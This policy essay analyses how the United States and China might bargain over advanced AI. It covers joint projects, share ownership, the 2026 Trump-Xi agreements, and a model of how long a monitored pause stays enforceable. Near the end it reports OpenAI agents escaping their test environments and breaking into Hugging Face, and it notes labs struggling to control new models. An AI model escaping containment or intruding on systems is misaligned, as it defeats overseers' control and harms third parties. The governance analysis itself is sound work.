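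MacAskill would encrypt the model and split the key among the founders using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. Any six of the nine pieces could reconstruct the key, while five would reveal nothing about it. This would protect the model in storage, but to use it, the project would normally have to decrypt it on some country's chips. The government that controlled the building might then be able to copy the model, so the founders would still have to trust whoever hosted the machines.

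Both proposals limit access to reduce the risk. Hausenloy and colleagues would open the moratorium to every country but restrict access to the most advanced research, and Forethought would reserve full technical access for a small group of founders. Countries that joined without such access would have to trust the founders' account of what they were building.

A joint project would also have to decide quickly. Intelsat took two years to set up after Congress authorised it, and its members settled most questions unanimously. But MacAskill counts every deployment as a major decision, and AI companies now release new models every few months. During an intelligence explosion, even the 60 days that Intelsat allowed for disagreement could cover several generations of models. A rule that let a project pause quickly but required a large majority to continue would suit members who feared losing control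 of AI. It would suit the United States less, because any delay would give a rival outside the project time to catch up.

### Buying shares instead of founding a project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to share the gains from AGI without a joint project. Companies would go on developing AI while people and governments around the world bought shares in them. The companies would have stronger internal checks and work under rules set by their host government. Governments would also try to protect foreign shareholders' investments from seizure, and could add international agreements where these were useful and feasible.

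Letting other states buy shares in AI companies would be quicker to arrange than a new international organisation, and Bostrom favours it especially if AGI is coming soon. The American government would not have to pay for a huge project or take over its companies. A lagging state could also insure itself by buying whatever shares were on sale, without asking anyone's permission. Even a small holding would help if the state valued resources logarithmically. For example, if a state would otherwise be left with 1 unit out of 10,000, a claim on 1% of the total would give it 100 units, which on a logarithmic scale is halfway between having 1 unit and having all 10,000.

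The shares would give a foreign government much less control than a founder of MacAskill's project would have. The government could not block a deployment or shut down a data centre, and large profits would still go to the companies' founders and early investors. The companies would also keep racing unless their own government stopped them. MacAskill's project requires more from its members because it would end that race among them.

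Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government to honour their property rights. They can reasonably expect the United States to do so while it needs foreign capital and suppliers. But if an American company gave its government a decisive strategic advantage, that government could seize the foreign shares or tax away their value, and the owners could do little about it. Share ownership therefore protects lagging states least if one state becomes dominant, and works better if AI makes companies enormously rich without giving any government such an advantage.

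## Are governments paying enough attention to strike a bargain now?

The agreements and shared projects described so far would each require a major concession from at least one country. The United States would have to give up its lead in algorithms, stop training better models or let others own nearly half of the most valuable project in the world. China would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Leaders are unlikely to make these concessions unless they believe AI could soon decide which states can defend themselves. Very capable AI is most likely to convince them, but by the time it exists they may also be able to see who is winning.

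### Belief tends to come late

MacAskill expects American leaders to see AI as roughly comparable to electricity, but he also considers what would happen if they took an intelligence explosion seriously, which Forethought thinks is less likely. They would believe that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year and that the economy could start doubling every year. An international project would then be more likely, because Washington would accept much larger sacrifices and other countries would make more extreme threats to be let in.

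The example of the 10,000 units shows how much belief a costly deal needs. It took for granted that one side would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that each government gives an intelligence explosion a probability q. If the explosion comes, the deal splits the 10,000 units evenly. If it never comes, the deal will have slowed AI for nothing and left each country with half the resources it would otherwise have had. With logarithmic values, losing half costs about 0.3, and an even split is worth about 3.7. A government whose chance of winning the race is p should therefore sign if

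q × (3.7 − 4p) > (1 − q) × 0.3.

| American chance of winning | Probability of an explosion at which Washington should sign | Probability at which Beijing should sign |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 70% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 38% | 9% |
| 90% | 75% | 8% |

When the race is level, a 15% chance of an intelligence explosion is enough for both countries to favor a deal. Once the United States has a 90% chance of winning, its leaders have to be 75% sure that the explosion is coming. Better AI will probably make them more confident of that, but it may also raise their chance of winning, and then they would need to be surer still. They can be less sure if the deal requires them to give up less. If slowing down when no explosion was coming meant giving up only a tenth of each country's resources, a United States with an 80% chance of winning should sign at a probability of about 8%.

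Amodei described the same difficulty in his June essay, from the point of view of a company asking for regulation. People in the industry could see how fast AI was improving, but anyone who looked only at what it could do in 2023 or 2024 saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. He found it hard to convince most policymakers to do anything. He granted that the doubters had a point, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a law written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which would at least show governments what was coming.

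A treaty written too early could also fail by limiting the wrong thing. Bohr faced a harder version of this problem in 1944, when he asked Roosevelt and Churchill to bargain over the atomic bomb before it had been tested.

However, evidence that the stakes are high can come before evidence of who will win. Governments learned this spring that AI could be dangerous, when Chinese models were still only months behind American ones. If leaders now believe the stakes are high but are still unsure who will win, the conditions for a bargain are better than in 2024 and perhaps better than they will be later.

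### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times this year. In Beijing in May, they agreed to set up boards on trade and investment. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology. The Council on Foreign Relations called the boards a "management device" that excluded AI, advanced chips and export controls. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that the two countries had agreed after the visit to hold a dialogue on developing and governing AI.

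That dialogue took shape when Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said its development should always be "under human control". The two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

The White House published the results late the next day. Its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments would also open a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

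Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. American negotiators had earlier proposed a system for incidents that threatened national security.

The dialogue's name uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including the systems people already use. Trump prefers that term, and both governments agreed to adopt it. The name therefore doesn't show that either government expects AI to outperform the best humans at almost everything.

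On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described more ambitious plans in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems".

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions in the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.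 The first would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the commitment will work. It extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both measures could still be useful. If an American or Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent, it could use the channel to tell the other government that an intrusion was an accident. That would reduce the risk of mistaking an accident for sabotage, or sabotage for an accident. In Fearon's terms, the measures help with private information but not with the commitment problem.

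### What they left out

The two governments have not agreed to limit training runs, cap compute, inspect each other's data centres or share the gains from AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes a rule under which data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need American licences for advanced American chips. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home.

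Scandal may have made such rules more likely. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had just resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials were investigating for possible ties to a Chinese spy agency. Huang had done much to shape the White House's approach to China and AI, and the affair encouraged members of Congress who wanted stricter controls. (Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.)

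In the same week, Trump told the leaders at APEC that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, which governments had to manage carefully. He then said that the United States opposed any "robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had set a similar limit on the dialogue in September, writing that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

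The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December Trump said Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). The remarks Interfax quoted were about respect and mutual understanding, not AI.

Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and that the two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. The G20 summit offers little room for a wider agreement on AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the American hosts had cut back the agenda, and they have also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

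### Why AI became harder to ignore

The biggest change in official attitudes came from AI's ability to hack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved very good at finding security flaws in software, and Amodei calls it the clearest proof that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". By May, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the White House had spent a month arguing over how to regulate the release of such models, after denouncing that kind of regulation for more than a year. Amodei credits a later executive order with moving slightly towards a larger government role.

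A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum on the May summit from Stanford's DigiChina, describes a fear in Beijing that American companies will build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, whose telephone networks and infrastructure would remain exposed. That fear gives China an incentive to accept rules on misuse and crisis communication. But the contributor thinks Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably write rules and speed up development at the same time.

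American voters have been paying attention to AI too, though mostly to issues other than a bargain. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local ballot measures about them, and CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Amodei had argued in June that hostility to data centres was largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI.

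Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the newsletter Transformer, AI decided few races, but strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. Voters worried about their jobs or electricity bills may well support slower AI development, but they have no particular reason to want a treaty with China. Angry voters could just as easily want their government to beat China and tax the proceeds.

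Other governments have asked for more than the United States and China have offered. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

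Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Kratsios had ruled out something close to this in September. The two states with the most advanced AI can ignore both appeals with few consequences, so the appeals are better evidence of other governments' concern than of the chances of a bargain between those two states.

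### Is this enough for a real bargain?

The optimistic reading is based on how quickly the two governments took up AI. In May neither government's account of the summit mentioned technology, and six months later the two presidents had a dialogue, a planned channel for incidents and a common position on military AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who already meet regularly could also negotiate a larger agreement faster if another shock changed their leaders' minds.

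George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng, thinks that on trade the two countries may start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, because early results can build trust. Small agreements on AI could build trust in the same way. Forethought also wants people to work out detailed plans for a shared project now, in case some event suddenly changes political opinion.

The sceptical reading is that the measures so far require little of either side and leave the competition alone. Bessent said something close to this when he explained that rivalry would not affect the military agreement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He meant this as reassurance, and it is a fair point, since a promise is easy to keep when it requires neither side to give up an advantage. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence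 against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Trump's reasons are similar. He told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Berkowitz notes that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI. Outside the administration, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged him before the September summit not to trade American leverage on technology for "tactical stability".

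Statements like these are imperfect evidence of what a government would accept. Negotiators often rule out a concession in public until they get something for it, and the United States was still building battleships on the day Hughes offered to scrap them. This administration has already changed its mind about regulating AI at home. The chip rule is stronger evidence than the speeches, because it is costly for American companies and the White House allowed it days before a friendly summit. This suggests the administration thinks protecting the lead is worth some risk to the talks.

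Greater attention has strengthened the case for a lead as well as for a deal. The hacking skills that persuaded the White House to consider regulation also gave it a reason to keep the best models and chips from China. Amodei thinks stricter export controls and the testing of new models both appeal to people across the political spectrum. He calls 2026 a "window of opportunity" for policy, but mainly for domestic laws and a coalition of democracies. The American and Chinese governments are also recruiting partners. Chen told Fortune that China's new AI organisation in Shanghai could be seen as its answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India.

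The sceptical reading fits the evidence better so far. A government that gave an intelligence explosion a 1% chance would still gain from a telephone line and a promise to keep humans in charge of major attacks, so agreeing to them reveals very little about what it believes. The same applies to China's statements. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Xi repeated in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, which sounds more open to limits than Trump's speech. But the side that is behind has less to lose from limits, as the table above shows, and a general call for control doesn't commit Chinese laboratories to anything.

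Friendship between Trump and Xi might partly make up for the lack of belief that the stakes are high. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But an agreement that required substantial sacrifices would need to outlast Trump, who leaves office in January 2029, so he would also have to persuade the Senate or his successor that the stakes justified those sacrifices.

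The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised is the item most likely to show what the two governments believe. In a serious exchange, the United States would give up some of its advantage as the leader, because its experts would have to explain what they look for in dangerous models and perhaps what they have found. China would have to admit which of its own models nobody had tested. How much each side discloses would be better evidence of its concern than anything either president said in Shenzhen.

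## How long does the chance for an early agreement last?

Governments that wait until they are sure about AI can lose the chance of an early agreement in two ways. The surplus from a bargain shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear. The response window, the time a party has to react to a rival's breakout before that breakout becomes decisive, can also close, even if the odds of winning never change. If one side could cheat and win before anyone caught it, neither would have much reason to sign, even if both wanted a deal.

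*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how fast the response window could close during a pause in AI development.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In an all-out race, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

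The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the follower draws level. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress a each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

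ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If a follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, about 80% of its current progress must come from diffusion. The figure is 81% in Gan's full version, in which research speeds up over time. The leader has more than six months before the follower catches up because the follower gradually runs out of things to copy.

Suppose both countries pause. They stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute. After two years, each country has 16 times as many chips and could do its own research four times as fast. A follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it waited two years before cheating, it would need only 5.74 months.

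### What catching a cheat is worth

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. In the main example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out of the pause and its rival does not respond, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs are based on a 10% risk of catastrophe if both pause and 40% if both race.

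If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat ends up in an ordinary race worth 1.0. Let q be the chance of discovery in time. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5,

which means q must be at least 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors need roughly a 3% chance of discovering the breakout each month. With a window of 5.74 months, they need more than 6%. Monitoring costs rise in proportion, and neither government will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing together instead of racing.

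| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring equals the gain from an agreement when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which happens in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. Changing one assumption at a time shifts this date substantially.

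| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes a month after discovery | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

In the model, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third. This makes the pause more valuable to both sides, so each government is less tempted to cheat and would give up more to prevent cheating.

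This standard of deterrence is lenient. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would still succeed, and cheating is deterred only because the losses from a failed attempt are so large. A government that wanted to catch nine cheats out of ten would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would cost more than three times what either side gains from cooperating.

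### Scenario inputs, not estimates

Most of the numbers in the model are assumptions. The 12-month catch-up time, the six-month lag and the 18-month race come from judgments in a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on control over the future. The monitoring cost is also invented, and it counts only resources. It leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

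The results depend heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. The underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80%, twice the figure in the main example. When Gan used the scenario's own risks, the two governments would cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, they would stop cooperating almost as soon as they started.

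The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates. When Gan lengthened the race from 18 to 36 months, the cut-off moved only from month 18.9 to 19.1. In every variant that gave the countries any time to respond, they had less time after two years. This follows from the assumption that chips accumulate during the pause. If the parties also stopped adding chips, as Forethought prefers, this cause of the shrinking window would disappear.

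### Plan A's five years

Plan A's long pause begins in 2035 and lasts 60 months. Gan's main example supports a pause less than a third as long, or less than half as long with matched safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring raises the figure to 31.8 months, about half the planned length. That figure partly reflects the 36-month pause that Gan assumed, because near the end of a fixed pause, a government that cheats no longer has time to catch up before the other restarts on schedule. In a longer pause, the less expensive monitoring would keep both governments cooperating for perhaps a few months more.

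Plan A differs from the model in ways that help the agreement. Inspectors would count chips and confine training to monitored data centres, whereas Gan's follower can secretly run its whole normal research programme. Switches that disable a rival's chips might also allow a faster response than restarting a research programme, and in the model each month of delay after discovery shortens the agreement by about four months.

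Other differences make Plan A harder to sustain. The AI Futures Project wants companies around the world to catch up with the frontier before the long pause, and its plan narrows the American advantage in compute to less than two to one. Both changes would leave less time to respond.

The project estimates that a secret programme with 1.5% of existing chips would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is much longer than Gan's 12 months because Gan's follower only has to match models that already exist, and it gets most of the way by copying. The follower is not much better equipped than the secret programme, since its own research is worth what 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide. Once it passes the frozen leader, it has nothing left to copy and advances at about 13% of the leader's speed.

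That gives a Plan A supporter a good reply. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader does nothing until the 36-month pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. If victory goes to whoever builds the strongest AI first, the follower still loses in this scenario. Gan's clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it for a crippling cyberattack.

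### Equals gain most and have least time

The insurance argument supports a deal between equals, but in Gan's model equals are also the hardest to police. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either government would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could start an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

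Two countries with equally good models have an even worse problem, because either would move ahead on the first day of a breakout. An agreement between them can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a country needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other, the two could cooperate until month 12.4. If a six-month lead were enough, they could never start cooperating.

Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. On Gan's assumptions, a country with a ninth of the leader's chips could do its own research about a third as fast. If it copied nothing, it would have to be at least about three months behind for the two countries to start a pause. China's lag in public models, roughly three to six months, just meets that requirement. Copying would raise the required lag,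 so even people who want to bargain now have a reason to protect laboratories' secrets. Gan finds that halving diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15.

A moderate gap may be a better starting point than strict equality. It reduces the surplus only a little in Forethought's example, and an advantage in compute can more than double the time available to catch a cheat. But Gan also finds that a strong leader can make its rival less willing to cooperate. If the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race, and the agreement preserved that share, the cut-off would fall from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

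Different terms could repair most of this damage. If the agreement promised the two countries equal control, even though the leader expected 60% from a race, the follower would have more to lose by cheating and the leader would still prefer the pause. Under Gan's formulas, the cut-off would then come at about month 17. So if the leader uses its strength to demand a larger share, the agreement may collapse sooner.

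Gan's model also leaves out the insurance value of a deal, because its governments care only about average payoffs. The case for an early bargain rests on governments' fear of losing everything. Governments with that fear would value racing less and give up more to avoid it. That might make an agreement between near equals feasible, though nobody has measured how much they would give up.

### When better algorithms need fewer chips

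Verification has mostly focused on chips because they are large, scarce and easier to count than ideas. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) called compute one of the most promising things to check, since frontier development needs so much of it. Anthropic's latest disclosure weakens that case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published data on how its models have improved. Most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

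Anthropic's disclosure that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train makes some proposed limits look far too high. The shared project MacAskill designed would let its members train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP on their own, at least ten times what most of those Claude models needed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wants American regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably still cover most of these models, but only until algorithms improved further.

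Hidden chips also become more useful. Under the assumptions behind MIRI's 16-chip limit, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months. Based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China's smuggled chips would fill dozens of such clusters. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, though fewer if it could copy someone else's methods.

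Better algorithms could also shorten Gan's response window. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year. If those gains were counted as extra compute, effective compute would double about every 3.3 months. In Gan's variant with a three-month doubling time, cooperation lasts until month 10.9. The comparison is rough because a real pause would forbid much of the research that produces these gains.

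In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Plan A would publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected under the plan, so the pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest ones may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that even with this year's best methods, matching the first version of Claude Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP. Small clusters may also gain less from published methods, because many algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence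 explosion?*). The number of chips a cheat has therefore still limits what it can do, but is a weaker guide than before to how close it is to the frontier.

Inspectors could look at how laboratories use their chips as well as how many they have. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies report how much compute goes to AI research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Kaplan's proposals include testing the capabilities of finished models and measuring how much of the research AI does itself, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

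Inspections of this kind expose far more secrets than counting chips does. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. If Anthropic will not publish that evidence, it is unlikely to want to show it to Chinese inspectors.

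### Could a missed chance come back?

Gan counts the 18.9 months from the start of a pause, so a delay in signing does not use them up. In the simulated full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, because the leader keeps moving too. At worst, a late pause would begin roughly where the original pause stood after seven months. The race itself sets a stricter deadline. In Gan's scenario, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half takes only three. Three-quarters of the danger comes in those last three months, so governments that waited for obvious proof might have only that long to agree.

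AI labs may be getting closer to that scenario. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that, in METR's assessment, Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago.

An incident could revive an agreement that had become too burdensome to police. Suppose a frightening accident raised both governments' estimate of the risk in a race from 40% to 50%. With Gan's other inputs unchanged, each would gain 1.8 from cooperating instead of 1.5, and they could tolerate a response window as short as 4.9 months instead of 6.9. A pause that had stopped being worthwhile in month 19 would become worthwhile again, even after month 24.

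Greater fear of a race can make an agreement harder to enforce. If both governments put the risk of a race above about 53%, one that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. This is why the scenario with an 80% risk has an opening date as well as a closing date. The two countries need about six months of joint safety research before a race looks safe enough for the threat to be believable.

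Parrack notes that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments this summer and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Forced pauses and a cancelled release had also delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might set American companies back less than it seemed. The incidents therefore made restraint less of a sacrifice as well as more urgent. Even so, the two governments did not agree to limit development at their September summit.

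The US government could also gain time for an agreement by slowing its own companies. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping AI research at 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require some form of slowdown almost immediately.

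Monitoring another country would take longer to arrange. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment Plan A needs to monitor data centres would take one to two years to develop. If an incident made both governments willing to sign, but that willingness lasted only a few months, they would have to begin the pause without the equipment unless someone had already built it.

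## What could hold an early bargain together once one side is stronger?

The main reason to doubt that an early bargain would last, even with monitoring equipment in place, is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep an agreement, so Chinese negotiators would want to know what else could make a stronger United States keep its word.

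### Why ordinary penalties are too weak

Patell and Guest doubted that a damaged reputation would restrain a state that could dominate everyone else, and Forethought has the same doubt about sanctions. In the worked example, a United States that was certain to win would get 5,000 units by honouring an even split and 10,000 by breaking it. To deter it, sanctions would have to destroy half of those 10,000 units, and China would have only 1 unit left to impose them with. Other countries could join in, but a dominant state would need little from them.

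With logarithmic values, the leader would stick to an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%, without any penalty for breaking it. An enforcement mechanism therefore has to prevent either side from becoming nearly certain of victory, or still work once one side is.

### Growing in step

Forethought's simplest proposal is for both states to grow in proportion, so that the balance stays roughly where it was when they signed. If one grows too fast, the other retaliates, so the deal is tested repeatedly in small ways over a long period. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, a permanent penalty of 1 unit a year, starting next year, is equivalent to losing 19 units today. A government would rarely gain that much from a small breach.

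This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both governments care enough about the future. An intelligence explosion could undermine all three conditions. If a government thinks that each year there is a 50% chance that one side becomes strong enough to ignore retaliation, the same stream of penalties is worth only about 0.9 units, so the government can gain from even a minor breach.

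The two states could also stay deliberately vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles so that neither superpower could attack without fear of retaliation. Each state could keep a way to disable the other's AI, as Plan A would with its destructible data centres. A state that cheated would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break the agreement. But it might build the decisive technology in secret, and Gan's model suggests that monitoring for this could eventually cost more than the agreement is worth.

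### Machines that bind their owners

Threats to retaliate would be more believable if AI systems carried them out, as Forethought suggested for Plan A's chips. The Soviet Union built a crude automatic system for this, known as Dead Hand, to launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. An AI system could match its punishment to the size of the breach.

A state could also bind itself by installing AI-controlled systems that would seriously damage it if it broke the deal. Both sides would inspect each other's systems to make sure they worked as described.

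Those inspections are the weak point, because finding a hidden exception in software could be much harder than counting chips. The systems would also have to be reliable, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites recent hacking incidents as evidence that AI companies already struggle to monitor and control new models. Many people want a deal because they fear an AI that nobody can switch off, but a punishment system would have to resist its own government's attempts to switch it off.

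### A shared enforcer and shared institutions

The United States and China could instead build a military force strong enough to deter both of them, and have AI systems control it to enforce the agreement. In the past, any such force would have become the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks AI could lessen this problem because the two states would design the enforcer together and could, in principle, check its motives and make them tamper-proof.

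The enforcer would also have to keep pace with the states it policed. If an American laboratory developed much stronger AI than the enforcer used, the enforcer would no longer be able to deter violations. It would therefore need continuing access to both countries' best technology, which the leading country could withhold.

A less dramatic option is to merge functions that both states perform, so that each depends on the other. European countries gradually combined their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. In AI, the obvious candidate is chip production. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest, in *Part III* of a report on using AI chips to enforce agreements, that countries could spread production so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

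Dependence on a partner restrains a state only while replacing that partner would take too long. European integration took decades, while Washington and Beijing are currently separating their chip supply chains. The leader could also stockpile chips before breaking away, or use advanced AI to work out how to make the missing parts itself.

### One laboratory for both countries

Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so the follower would catch up immediately if the leader shared its best model. But a promise to share is hard to believe, because a state could keep its best model secret and hand over an inferior one.

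They therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the joint laboratory, which would recruit the best researchers from each country and produce an American and a Chinese version of each model. Ideas that leaked between the two groups would help the project instead of harming it. Each country would hold a copy of every finished model, so it would keep those models even if the two countries later fell out.

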